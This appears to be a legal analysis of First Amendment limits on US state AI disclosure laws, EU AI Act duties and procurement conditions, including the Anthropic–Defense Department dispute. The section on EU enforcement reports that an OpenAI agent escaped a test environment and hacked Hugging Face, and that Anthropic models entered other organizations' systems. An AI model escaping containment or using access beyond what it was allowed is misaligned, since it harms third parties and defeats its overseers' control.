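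The requirement to publish the auditor's report is easier to attack. An Illinois developer would have to post an outsider's criticism on its own website, much as Pacific Gas and Electric would have had to mail a critic's views to its customers. The comparison is imperfect because the developer chooses the auditor, who checks compliance rather than campaigning for a cause. Public companies have also published their auditors' opinions for decades. Illinois could avoid the question by posting the reports itself.

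The auditor checks compliance with the duties to publish a framework and model reports, so it would have less to verify if a court struck down the requirement to include risk assessments in those documents.

### Who might sue

Developers that backed these laws have little reason to challenge them. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed SB 315 before the legislature passed it in May, according to *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* (Zimmermann, 2026). The Daily Herald, a suburban Chicago newspaper, reported that legislators amended the bill to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans and others about auditors' qualifications and proprietary information. They also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out private lawsuits. Companies that endorsed a law can still sue later. New York's office could also test the industry's support by using its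 power to demand more of developers.

xAI is the likeliest developer to sue, since it has already challenged AB 2013 and Colorado's AI Act. It would have trouble arguing that a safety framework is a heavy burden, though, because it has published one. It would be better off attacking the risk assessments alone.

Trade groups such as NetChoice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce could sue so that no developer has to do so in its own name. The frontier AI laws cover only a few similar companies and require the same disclosures from each, so a facial challenge would be easier than it was in *Moody*.

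The federal government also opposes some state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025). The order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI rules that conflict with federal policy, according to National Law Review's *Trump Signs Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws* (2025). The order also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that may compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. It restricts some federal broadband money for states that do not comply with the administration's policy.

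States were not deterred. Six months later, Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* that Illinois and other states were increasingly passing AI laws.

The task force is not well placed to bring its own compelled-speech case, because SB 53 does not require the federal government to say anything. It would more naturally argue that a state law conflicts with federal law or burdens interstate commerce, or file a brief supporting a developer. An executive order cannot displace a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress or a valid regulation under one, and SB 53 already yields to any federal law that preempts it.

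### Disclosure or direct regulation

If states cannot require developers to describe their risks, they may regulate developers' conduct instead. A legislature could require secure storage for model weights, ban the release of any model that fails a test for help with biological weapons, or make developers liable for the damage their models cause. These rules would not require a company to state an opinion publicly, but complying with them would cost much more than writing a report. They could also block a release, since a developer can release its model even if its published framework is embarrassing, but not if the model fails a mandatory test.

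On this view, a company that defeats a disclosure law may face prescriptive rules instead. *Sanchez* already gives states an incentive to turn to such rules on emissions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), which is not hostile to the industry, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. SB 53 itself requires a state department to review the definition of a frontier model every year, a sign of how quickly definitions may become outdated.

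Some advocates of direct control have already gone to court. According to the Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, four groups, including Public Citizen, have filed suit in San Francisco against five developers under California's Unfair Competition Law, asking a judge to freeze development of more advanced models. Their complaint relies partly on warnings from the companies' own executives. The allegations are so far unproven, and a freeze would be an extraordinary order.

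Litigation of this kind can also bring out information that a disclosure law could not. Courts can compel testimony and documents, and a company cannot refuse a witness summons just because it would prefer to stay silent. But the evidence usually goes first to the parties, and in an ordinary damages suit it emerges after someone has been hurt.

The prediction that direct rules would replace disclosure has weaknesses, because rules about what a model may say also raise speech claims. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* criticizes SB 1119, which requires "reasonable measures" to stop companion chatbots from, for example, encouraging suicide or flattering children excessively. FIRE argues that the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about training data, fine-tuning and filters. If courts agree, a state could not escape the doctrine by ordering a model to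 refuse requests. FIRE is also concerned about sweeping liability for what other people do with AI tools. It accepts that the state can regulate physical hazards, such as a toy that could choke a child. A rule requiring developers to secure model weights resembles that kind of regulation more closely than a rule about flattery does. A rule against helping users build a nerve agent falls somewhere between the two, because the help consists of words but could lead to deaths.

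Direct rules also depend on disclosure. An agency that bans models above a certain level of danger needs to see test results, so developers would have to report them. Courts would probably be more lenient toward a report that an agency needs to enforce a safety standard than toward one written mainly for the public, but both would raise a compelled-speech question.

The political record is the strongest reason to doubt the prediction. In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down, and a year later he signed SB 53. New York also dropped its audit requirement. Illinois kept its requirement, with support from two leading developers and a later start date. States were free to choose stricter rules but mostly chose disclosure. If the courts ruled out disclosure, many states might pass nothing, although audit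 and security rules would have a reasonable chance of passing.

Congress could also prevent states from adopting alternatives. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a bipartisan draft of June 2026 that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". The federal disclosure duty would face the same First Amendment objections as SB 53. If Congress passed such a bill and a court struck down the disclosure duty but left the bar on state laws in place, states could not regulate model development themselves until the three years ended.

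## European disclosure duties as a substitute

If American courts struck down the state laws, Americans could still read whatever the same developers publish under European law. The European Union's AI Act applies to companies that put a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) on the market in the EU, wherever they are based. The Act could replace California's training-data law fairly well, but it would be a poor substitute for the state laws on catastrophic risk, because developers send most of the information it requires on those risks to a regulator that must keep it confidential.

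### Duties under the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official copy of the provision as of July 2026, lists the duties of every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider must keep technical documentation, including its test results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must tell businesses that build on the model what the model can and cannot do, and it must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The only thing it must make public is "a sufficiently detailed summary" of the content it used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Even developers who release their models under an open-source license must publish this summary, although most of them are exempt from the documentation duties.

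The European Parliament and Council's *Annex XI* (2024) requires the technical file to contain much more, including the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and release date.

Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model falls in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a duty to notify the Commission. Article 55 doesn't require providers to publish anything.

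The European duties cover a broader set of risks than California's. These risks include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control and cyberattacks, but also harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An American court would probably see a required opinion on harmful manipulation as more political than one on nerve agents.

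### The Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission released in July 2025. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

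Under the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), signatories commit to writing a safety framework and, for each model with systemic risk, a model report. The report describes the model, the risks the developer examined, its test results and safeguards, and its reasons for judging the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market. A US law requiring such a report would compel almost exactly the kind of judgment that is most vulnerable to First Amendment challenge in the Ninth Circuit.

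The public gets much less. Signatories promise to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The developer initially decides whether publication is necessary, so a reader who finds no summary can't easily tell whether the developer thought it unnecessary or ignored the promise.

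Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories to the EU's AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's list includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta refused to sign, and its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, 2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter, saying that it "supports AI safety" (The Standard, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*).

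A company that does not sign the code of practice is still bound by the Act, but it must satisfy the Commission in some other way and has made no promise to publish anything about risk. Meta did not sign, so the risk disclosures it must publish under California's SB 53 have no public equivalent in Europe. xAI is suing over California's training-data law, but the Act requires it to publish a training summary in Europe whether or not it signed the code's copyright and transparency chapters.

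### What reaches the public

California's AB 2013 and SB 53, together with Illinois' audit requirement, impose six main duties to publish. The table compares them with the European rules.

| American duty to publish | Public European counterpart | What the AI Office can see |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data summary | Yes, under Article 53 | Further detail in the technical file |
| Safety framework | Partly: a summary from Code signatories, where necessary | The whole framework |
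| Reasons for changing the framework | No | Signatories' record of changes and reasons |
| Basic facts about each new model | Partly: the training summary identifies the provider and model | Intended tasks, use policies, architecture and size |
| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Partly: high-level results from signatories, where necessary | The full model report |
| Yearly audit report | No | Signatories' reports from outside evaluators |

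Of the six American disclosure duties, only the training-data summary has a full public counterpart in Europe. Three have a partial counterpart, and two have none. The partial counterparts for frameworks and risk assessments are the weakest because they depend on the Code, and these are the duties whose loss in American courts would matter most.

Incident reports are confidential in both California and Europe, so European reports could replace the information California's officials receive only if European officials shared them.

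### A European summary beside a California statement

OpenAI has published both a California statement and a European summary for GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission published the template for the European summary on July 24, 2025, and intends it as a "common minimal baseline" (European Commission, *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content*, 2025). The table compares OpenAI's California statement with what the template calls for OpenAI to disclose about Astra.

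| Topic | OpenAI's California statement | The EU template |
|---|---|---|
| Public data | It used publicly available data | Names of the large public datasets, and the websites that supplied the most data |
| Data from partners | It used data obtained with third parties | Whether it licensed data from rights holders, and what type |
| Users' data | It used information from users and human trainers | Whether it used data from its models or its other services |
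| Synthetic data | It used some | What type, and which models generated it |
| Size | Trillions of tokens | A choice of ranges; the highest for text is more than 10 trillion tokens |
| Dates | Collection began around 2018 | The latest date of collection |

The list of websites is the biggest gain. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a developer that takes training data from the internet must publish a list of the sites from which it took the most. For most companies, the list must cover the top 10 percent of domains by volume of content. A newspaper publisher could check whether its own site is on the list, which nobody could do if the developer's disclosure referred only to public data.

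The template improves much less on the other topics. Its size range is hardly more exact than "trillions". For licensed data, California's statute requires developers to disclose the sources or owners of the datasets, while the template lets them confirm that they have licensing deals without naming the other party. OpenAI's California statement doesn't name its licensing partners either, so in practice the two disclosures are about equally informative.

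The two disclosures also have different purposes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summary helps copyright holders judge what kinds of content a developer used and whether the developer met the conditions for lawful data mining. That purpose would be awkward to rely on in the Ninth Circuit, since copyright holders may not be customers, but European lawmakers did not have to connect the duty to a sale.

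Few developers complied in the first year. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for every published summary and had found five by January 12, 2026, none from a major provider. They warned that developers could still evade the duty by filling in the template vaguely or in bad faith.

### Why the First Amendment does not reach Brussels

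The First Amendment limits federal, state and local governments in the United States, but not the European Commission. OpenAI therefore has no First Amendment claim when the Commission orders it to publish a summary, even though it is an American company and its staff may write the summary in San Francisco.

A developer could instead challenge a disclosure duty under European law. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, including that of businesses, but European judges usually ask whether a limit is proportionate rather than first choosing a tier of scrutiny, as American courts do. In a 2016 case involving Philip Morris, the EU's Court of Justice upheld a ban on certain statements on cigarette packets, even if they were accurate. A duty to state facts about a product would have a good chance of being upheld by the same court.

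The First Amendment could matter if the Commission asked an American court to enforce its decisions. In 2001 a federal judge in California held that the First Amendment barred French groups from enforcing a French court order against Yahoo over Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. An appeals court later dismissed the case on other grounds. But the Commission rarely needs an American court, because the large developers have European customers and revenue, and it can fine them or restrict their access to the European market.

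### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in revenue could face a fine of up to €600 million, compared with a maximum of $1 million per violation under SB 53. The Commission can fine a company for ignoring a request for information, giving a misleading answer, or refusing access to a model for testing. The company is entitled to a hearing first, and the Court of Justice can reduce or cancel the fine.

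The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One covered model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. The number suggests that most of the market was still ignoring the duty a year after it took effect, although developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models released before August 2025.

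It is less certain whether the requests were binding. Mondaq calls them legally binding and dates them August 29. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them August 24 and reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". In other parts of the Act, a company may decline to answer a simple request. But the European Commission's *Article 91*, which covers general-purpose models, has no such exception and provides that the company "shall supply the information requested". Companies therefore had to answer unless the AI Office relied on some other power.

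Two sets of hacking incidents were a harder test of the European duties. In July an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its models had entered other organizations' systems. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission learned of the incidents before the public did.

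Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, citing Euronews, reported that by mid-October the Commission had found the companies' voluntary answers inadequate and demanded more. The Commission had not found a breach or imposed a penalty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a product goes on the market, and Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt it applies. A Commission official argued that it can apply if the escape affects the European market.

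That is a reasonable reading for an attack on a company with European users. It would not cover a dangerous test result that never leaves the laboratory, which is the kind of risk that SB 53's summaries of internal use are meant to report to California. The public also sees little of this supervision. Americans know about the incidents mainly because the companies and Hugging Face described them publicly, and the Commission will not normally publish the answers to its questions.

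### Where the substitute could fail

A developer owes a training summary only if it puts the model on the European market. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal models (which handle images as well as text) in the EU because it considered the regulatory environment unpredictable, although its dispute at the time was mainly about privacy law. A developer could also withhold a model from the EU to avoid the AI Act, and Americans would then be using a model without the disclosures the Act requires. Most large developers would lose too much revenue to do this routinely, but a company might delay a European release by several months, and by then its American customers could have moved on to the next model.

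Some models are never sold to the general public. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking capabilities. Such access helps officials prepare, but outsiders learn nothing unless the agency publishes its findings.

Confidentiality is a more serious limit, because it applies to every model. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information they obtain (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 78 Confidentiality*). Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that the rule favors companies, because a bare claim of secrecy is often enough to block access, while officials must show that disclosure is "strictly necessary". In the statute, though, that phrase limits what authorities may request, not what they may publish. Article 78 also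 preserves their power to issue warnings. The Commission could therefore tell the public that a model is dangerous without releasing the developer's report, but nothing obliges it to do so for the benefit of people in the United States.

The US government may also press the EU to relax its rules. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that large European antitrust fines on American technology companies had annoyed President Trump. In a February 2025 memorandum, the White House had already threatened tariffs over foreign fines and regulations targeting American companies. European officials might therefore accept a vague training summary to avoid a trade dispute.

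The federal government would find it much harder to stop the companies from publishing. A law that barred OpenAI from posting its European summary would restrict truthful speech, and OpenAI would have a far stronger First Amendment argument against it than xAI has against California.

European politicians may weaken the Act even without American pressure. The EU amended it in July 2026, and the Council of the EU's text of the amending regulation describes the changes as targeted fixes for problems in carrying out the law. The main delays affected rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and Article 53 was left unchanged. But the details of Article 53's requirements depend on documents that are easier to change than the Act. The AI Office writes the template, the Commission can amend the list of what goes into the technical file, and official standards may eventually replace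 the Code. Dropping the required list of websites from the template would remove most of what the European rules add to California's law.

### Use by American regulators and courts

American officials may read and quote anything that a developer publishes for Europe. If OpenAI stated in its training-data summary that it had not trained on users' conversations and the Federal Trade Commission found that it had, the agency could treat the summary as a deceptive statement to consumers. SB 53's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk would probably also cover a model report summary written to satisfy the Code of Practice. A copyright plaintiff could use the training-data summary's list of websites as evidence that a developer had copied her work, and the developer could not easily keep the list out of court because the rules of evidence generally let a party use its opponent's own statements.

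A state could also post the European summaries on its own website, with its own comments, without compelling anyone to speak. If it instead required developers to post the summaries on their American websites, that would be a disclosure mandate, which developers could challenge under the First Amendment. The burden would be tiny, since the summaries already exist, but a court that applied strict scrutiny would still ask why the state could not link to them itself.

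Confidential files are harder to obtain. Article 78 lets the Commission share them, where necessary, with foreign regulators bound by an agreement to keep them confidential. A federal agency might qualify, but it is unclear whether California's emergency office would. If American officials asked the Commission to demand a report that they could not lawfully demand themselves, the developer could accuse them of evading the First Amendment. The closest precedent is *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech for them. The comparison is loose because the Commission acts under its own law and American officials would not be coercing it.

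In a lawsuit, a plaintiff could ask the developer for its copy of the report, since Article 78 binds authorities rather than the developer. An American judge could order the developer to hand it over, although judges who want to respect European confidentiality rules sometimes refuse requests for documents that companies prepared for the European Commission. The plaintiff would first need a valid claim, so this route helps people a model has already harmed much more than people deciding whether to use it.

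## Disclosure as a condition of government contracts and funding

American governments can also obtain information about AI models by making disclosure a condition of buying them. A state that orders every developer to publish a risk assessment is regulating speech, and it penalizes developers that disobey. When an agency buys only from developers that supply a risk assessment, it is choosing a supplier, and a developer that refuses loses the sale. Courts are more lenient toward purchasing conditions of this kind. But a large contract can be hard to turn down, so the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions limits the government's power to demand that someone give up a right in return for a contract, grant or other benefit.

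### How far a condition may reach

In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), doctors and family-planning clinics challenged rules attached to federal grants. The rules barred staff of a funded project from counseling patients about abortion or referring them for one, and required clinics to keep the project's premises and accounts separate from any abortion work. Five justices upheld the rules. Chief Justice Rehnquist reasoned that Congress may pay for one activity without paying for its alternative, and that the clinics could still discuss abortion in programs they financed themselves.

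In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a funding condition by a vote of 6–2. A 2003 law funded private groups to fight HIV and AIDS abroad, on condition that each adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. Several groups wanted to stay neutral, partly to keep the trust of the sex workers they were trying to help. Chief Justice Roberts distinguished conditions that define what the government is paying for from conditions that use the money to control speech outside the funded program. He put this condition in the second category because a group cannot profess a belief when it spends federal money and then disown it "on its own time and dime".

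Roberts admitted that the line is hard to draw, because a government can describe its program broadly enough to include almost any condition. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting with Justice Thomas, thought the policy was a sensible way to choose partners who shared the government's aims. His argument is stronger for purchases than for grants, since most buyers care who they deal with.

Both cases concerned grants. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), a Kansas county had ended its contract with a trash hauler who had criticized the commissioners, and the Court held that the First Amendment also protects contractors. Courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer. This test favors the government more than ordinary First Amendment review does.

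Two trial court rulings apply these ideas to contractors' disclosures. In 2015 a trial judge in Washington upheld, as a condition of federal contracts, a notice very similar to the union-rights poster that the D.C. Circuit had struck down for employers generally. But in October 2016 a Texas judge blocked a rule that made bidders for larger contracts report their labor law violations from the previous three years. The judge thought the rule compelled speech. It covered findings that companies were still contesting and violations outside government work. That ruling is the closest precedent for requiring an AI vendor to publish its record of safety incidents, but it was preliminary, and Congress repealed the rule in 2017 before an appeals court ruled.

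### What federal agencies ask of AI vendors

President Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set two principles for the language models that agencies buy. A model must give truthful answers and acknowledge uncertainty, and its developer must not build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A vendor can satisfy the second principle by disclosing to the agency, for example, the model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), specifications or evaluations.

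The Office of Management and Budget followed in December 2025 with memorandum M-26-04, which requires agencies to obtain at least the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report bad answers. Agencies may also ask how the developer trained the model and how it performed in evaluations. They had until March 11, 2026, to write these requirements into their purchasing policies.

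*Rust* easily covers such documents, because they describe the product the agency is buying. An agency may also specify the kind of answers it pays for, although the neutrality principle would almost certainly be unconstitutional as a rule for every chatbot in the country. The order would become vulnerable to constitutional challenge if officials used it to penalize a vendor for the politics of its consumer products. A system card may happen to discuss catastrophic risk, but the order does little for safety because its purpose is to reveal political slant.

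The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, proposed broader terms in March 2026. Its draft clause would let agencies use a vendor's model for any lawful government purpose and require the vendor to disclose whether it had configured the model to comply with foreign rules, such as the EU's AI Act.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets its information without buying anything. OpenAI and Anthropic signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute, giving it access to major new models before and after release. The agreements are voluntary, so they raise no compelled-speech problem unless officials threaten companies that decline. The institute published reports on two of these tests in late 2024. The center can test publicly downloadable models without an agreement,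 and in September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. In that evaluation, the government published its own judgment of risk in its own name, as judges have repeatedly suggested.

### State and city purchasing rules

States can attach disclosure conditions too. California's purchasing rules require bidders to disclose generative AI in what they offer and to complete a fact sheet about it. The GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments that San José started, publishes a similar form for vendors. It covers training data, performance measures and the circumstances in which a system performs poorly, which makes it more useful than many of the summaries that developers have posted under AB 2013. In March 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state departments to recommend certifications in which AI vendors would explain their safeguards against misuse.

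These rules have some protection from the federal campaign against state AI laws, because the December 2025 executive order proposed that Congress preempt such laws but exempted state purchasing. But a state cannot always avoid preemption by writing a regulation as a purchasing condition. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court struck down a law that barred the state from buying from companies that had repeatedly violated federal labor law. Wisconsin was punishing conduct that had nothing to do with the goods it bought, so the Court treated the law as regulation, which federal law preempted. *Gould* was not a speech case, but the Court considered a question much like the one in *Alliance for Open Society*, whether the condition reached beyond what the government was paying for.

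### One contract and two demands

Suppose a federal health agency offers $20 million for a language model that summarizes patients' records. It asks each bidder for a model card (a short document describing the model's purpose, training and limits) and the model's results on tests of medical accuracy and resistance to hacking. This demand is safe from a compelled-speech challenge because it defines the product the agency is buying, as a specification for steel or vaccines would.

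The agency can go further and ask the vendor to judge how likely the model is to leak a patient's records. A state that required that of every developer would risk strict scrutiny for compelling a risk characterization. Here, the agency is paying for the opinion along with the software, as it might pay an engineer for an opinion on a bridge. The False Claims Act also gives the vendor a strong reason to be honest, because a contractor that knowingly lies to get paid can owe three times the government's loss. On this contract, that could far exceed the maximum penalty under SB 53.

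The agency then also requires the vendor to publish a quarterly report on the catastrophic risks of all its models, including a consumer chatbot and an unreleased model. Most of those models have nothing to do with patients' records. The vendor would have to speak to the public, on its own website, about products the agency is not buying, and it could not stay silent outside its work on the contract. This requirement is very close to the condition in *Alliance for Open Society*.

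The agency could answer that it is buying from a trustworthy company and needs to know how the company handles danger generally, although this is the sort of broad description Roberts warned about. It could also point out that the HIV groups had to profess a belief, while the vendor's disclosures would be partly factual. A better answer is that some company-wide information bears directly on the purchase. If the vendor stores the weights of all its models on one network, a thief who breaks in to steal the unreleased model could take the health model as well. A confidential report on that network's security would probably be a valid condition, as would a report on the chatbot if it runs on the same underlying model and has leaked users' data.

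Similarly, federal purchasing rules already require large contractors to report certain convictions and civil judgments from the previous five years, but only those connected with federal contracts or grants. The blocked 2016 rule had no such limit. The AI disclosure demand becomes doubtful if a truthful answer would not help the agency decide whether to buy the model or how to use it safely, and more doubtful if the answer must also be made public.

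### Anthropic and the Defense Department

The government can also use its purchasing power to punish a company for what it has already said. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred their use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses", and on January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to include a similar provision in all its contracts for AI services. Anthropic kept both restrictions.

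Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree, or he would designate it a supply chain risk or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to provide the model. On February 26 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. On March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes. Anthropic sued in two courts because challenges under one of the statutes must go directly to the D.C. Circuit.

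On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), holding that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it notice and a chance to respond. The government argued that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the term quietly. Lin disagreed, noting that the department had accepted the restrictions for two years and first raised a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. The department's own memorandum said the risk had grown as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the formal designation, the official who wrote the memorandum told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

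The government argued for the more lenient test for contractors derived from *Umbehr*. Lin refused to apply it because the ban reached far beyond the government's own contracts, to dealings between private companies. She added that Anthropic would win under that test too. Her order leaves the department free to choose another vendor and to end its contracts lawfully.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by a vote of two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority attributed it to the refused contract term and found no connection with Anthropic's public advocacy. The statute before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act covers manipulation by "any person". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s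 Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority therefore required no malicious intent and asked only whether the department's concern was reasonable. The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and an objection by Anthropic to a possible military operation. Lin had considered what appear to be the same incidents. She found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the first and that Amodei had told the department the company did not object to the operation in the second.

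The rulings are easier to reconcile on scope than on motive. The D.C. Circuit reviewed an order about the department's own supply chain, which looks like a customer's decision. Lin also reviewed a government-wide ban and a boycott that no ordinary customer could impose. But Mondaq notes that the two cases rest on the same facts and record, and the judges drew opposite conclusions about whether speech drove the department's action.

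Each ruling stands for now. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the surviving designation as an active requirement, while Lin's permanent injunction blocks the other measures. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably take the case, since it has reversed rulings that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

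The Defense Department has a serious argument about the underlying contract. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor of essential military software keeping control over its lawful uses. But 17 former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that companies cannot promise safe products if any safeguard the department dislikes may lead to a designation (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

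The dispute was about how the department could use a product, so neither court decided whether a contract may require disclosure. But if refusing a term is not speech, a vendor that turns down a documentation clause may have little protection against exclusion from other work, unless the clause regulates speech outside the contract. The case also gives vendors a reason to say less in their published usage policies. Officials can see from these policies which limits a company will insist on, so a company that fears a designation may prefer to keep its policy vague.

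### Who is covered, and what the public learns

The federal government could use contract terms to require disclosure from most of the leading American developers. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even xAI, despite its lawsuit against California, has an interest in keeping federal customers. Contract terms don't reach a developer that sells only to consumers or private businesses, and the government has less leverage when a contract brings in little money. In August 2025 OpenAI offered ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for the first year. A company that turned down such a deal would lose little direct revenue, though it might lose later sales.

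The public sees much less than the agency does. Vendors deliver contract documents to officials, and the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold commercial information that a company keeps private. An agency that wanted to publish a model's test results could bargain for the right to do so, but it might have to pay more.

Contract terms also change quickly. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to purchasing guidance that emphasized risk management. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and his budget office replaced the guidance in April 2025. The Defense Department moved even faster, setting Anthropic a deadline that fell seven weeks after Hegseth's January memorandum. By contrast, repealing SB 53 would take a vote of the California legislature.

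On September 29, 2026, four days after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies committed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Unlike a government contract, the accord covers them whether or not they sell to the government. But it is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control'*, 2026). A vendor that breaks a government contract can lose its payment, and one that lies to an agency can owe triple damages.

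A company can sign such an accord without a First Amendment problem, because nobody has ordered it to speak. That would change if officials threatened a company's contracts to make it sign, and the Anthropic dispute makes such a threat plausible. The reported terms cover how companies should supervise themselves but not what they should publish. An external auditor may find serious faults, but outsiders would learn of them only if the company or the White House revealed them. Illinois, by contrast, will require developers to publish audit summaries.
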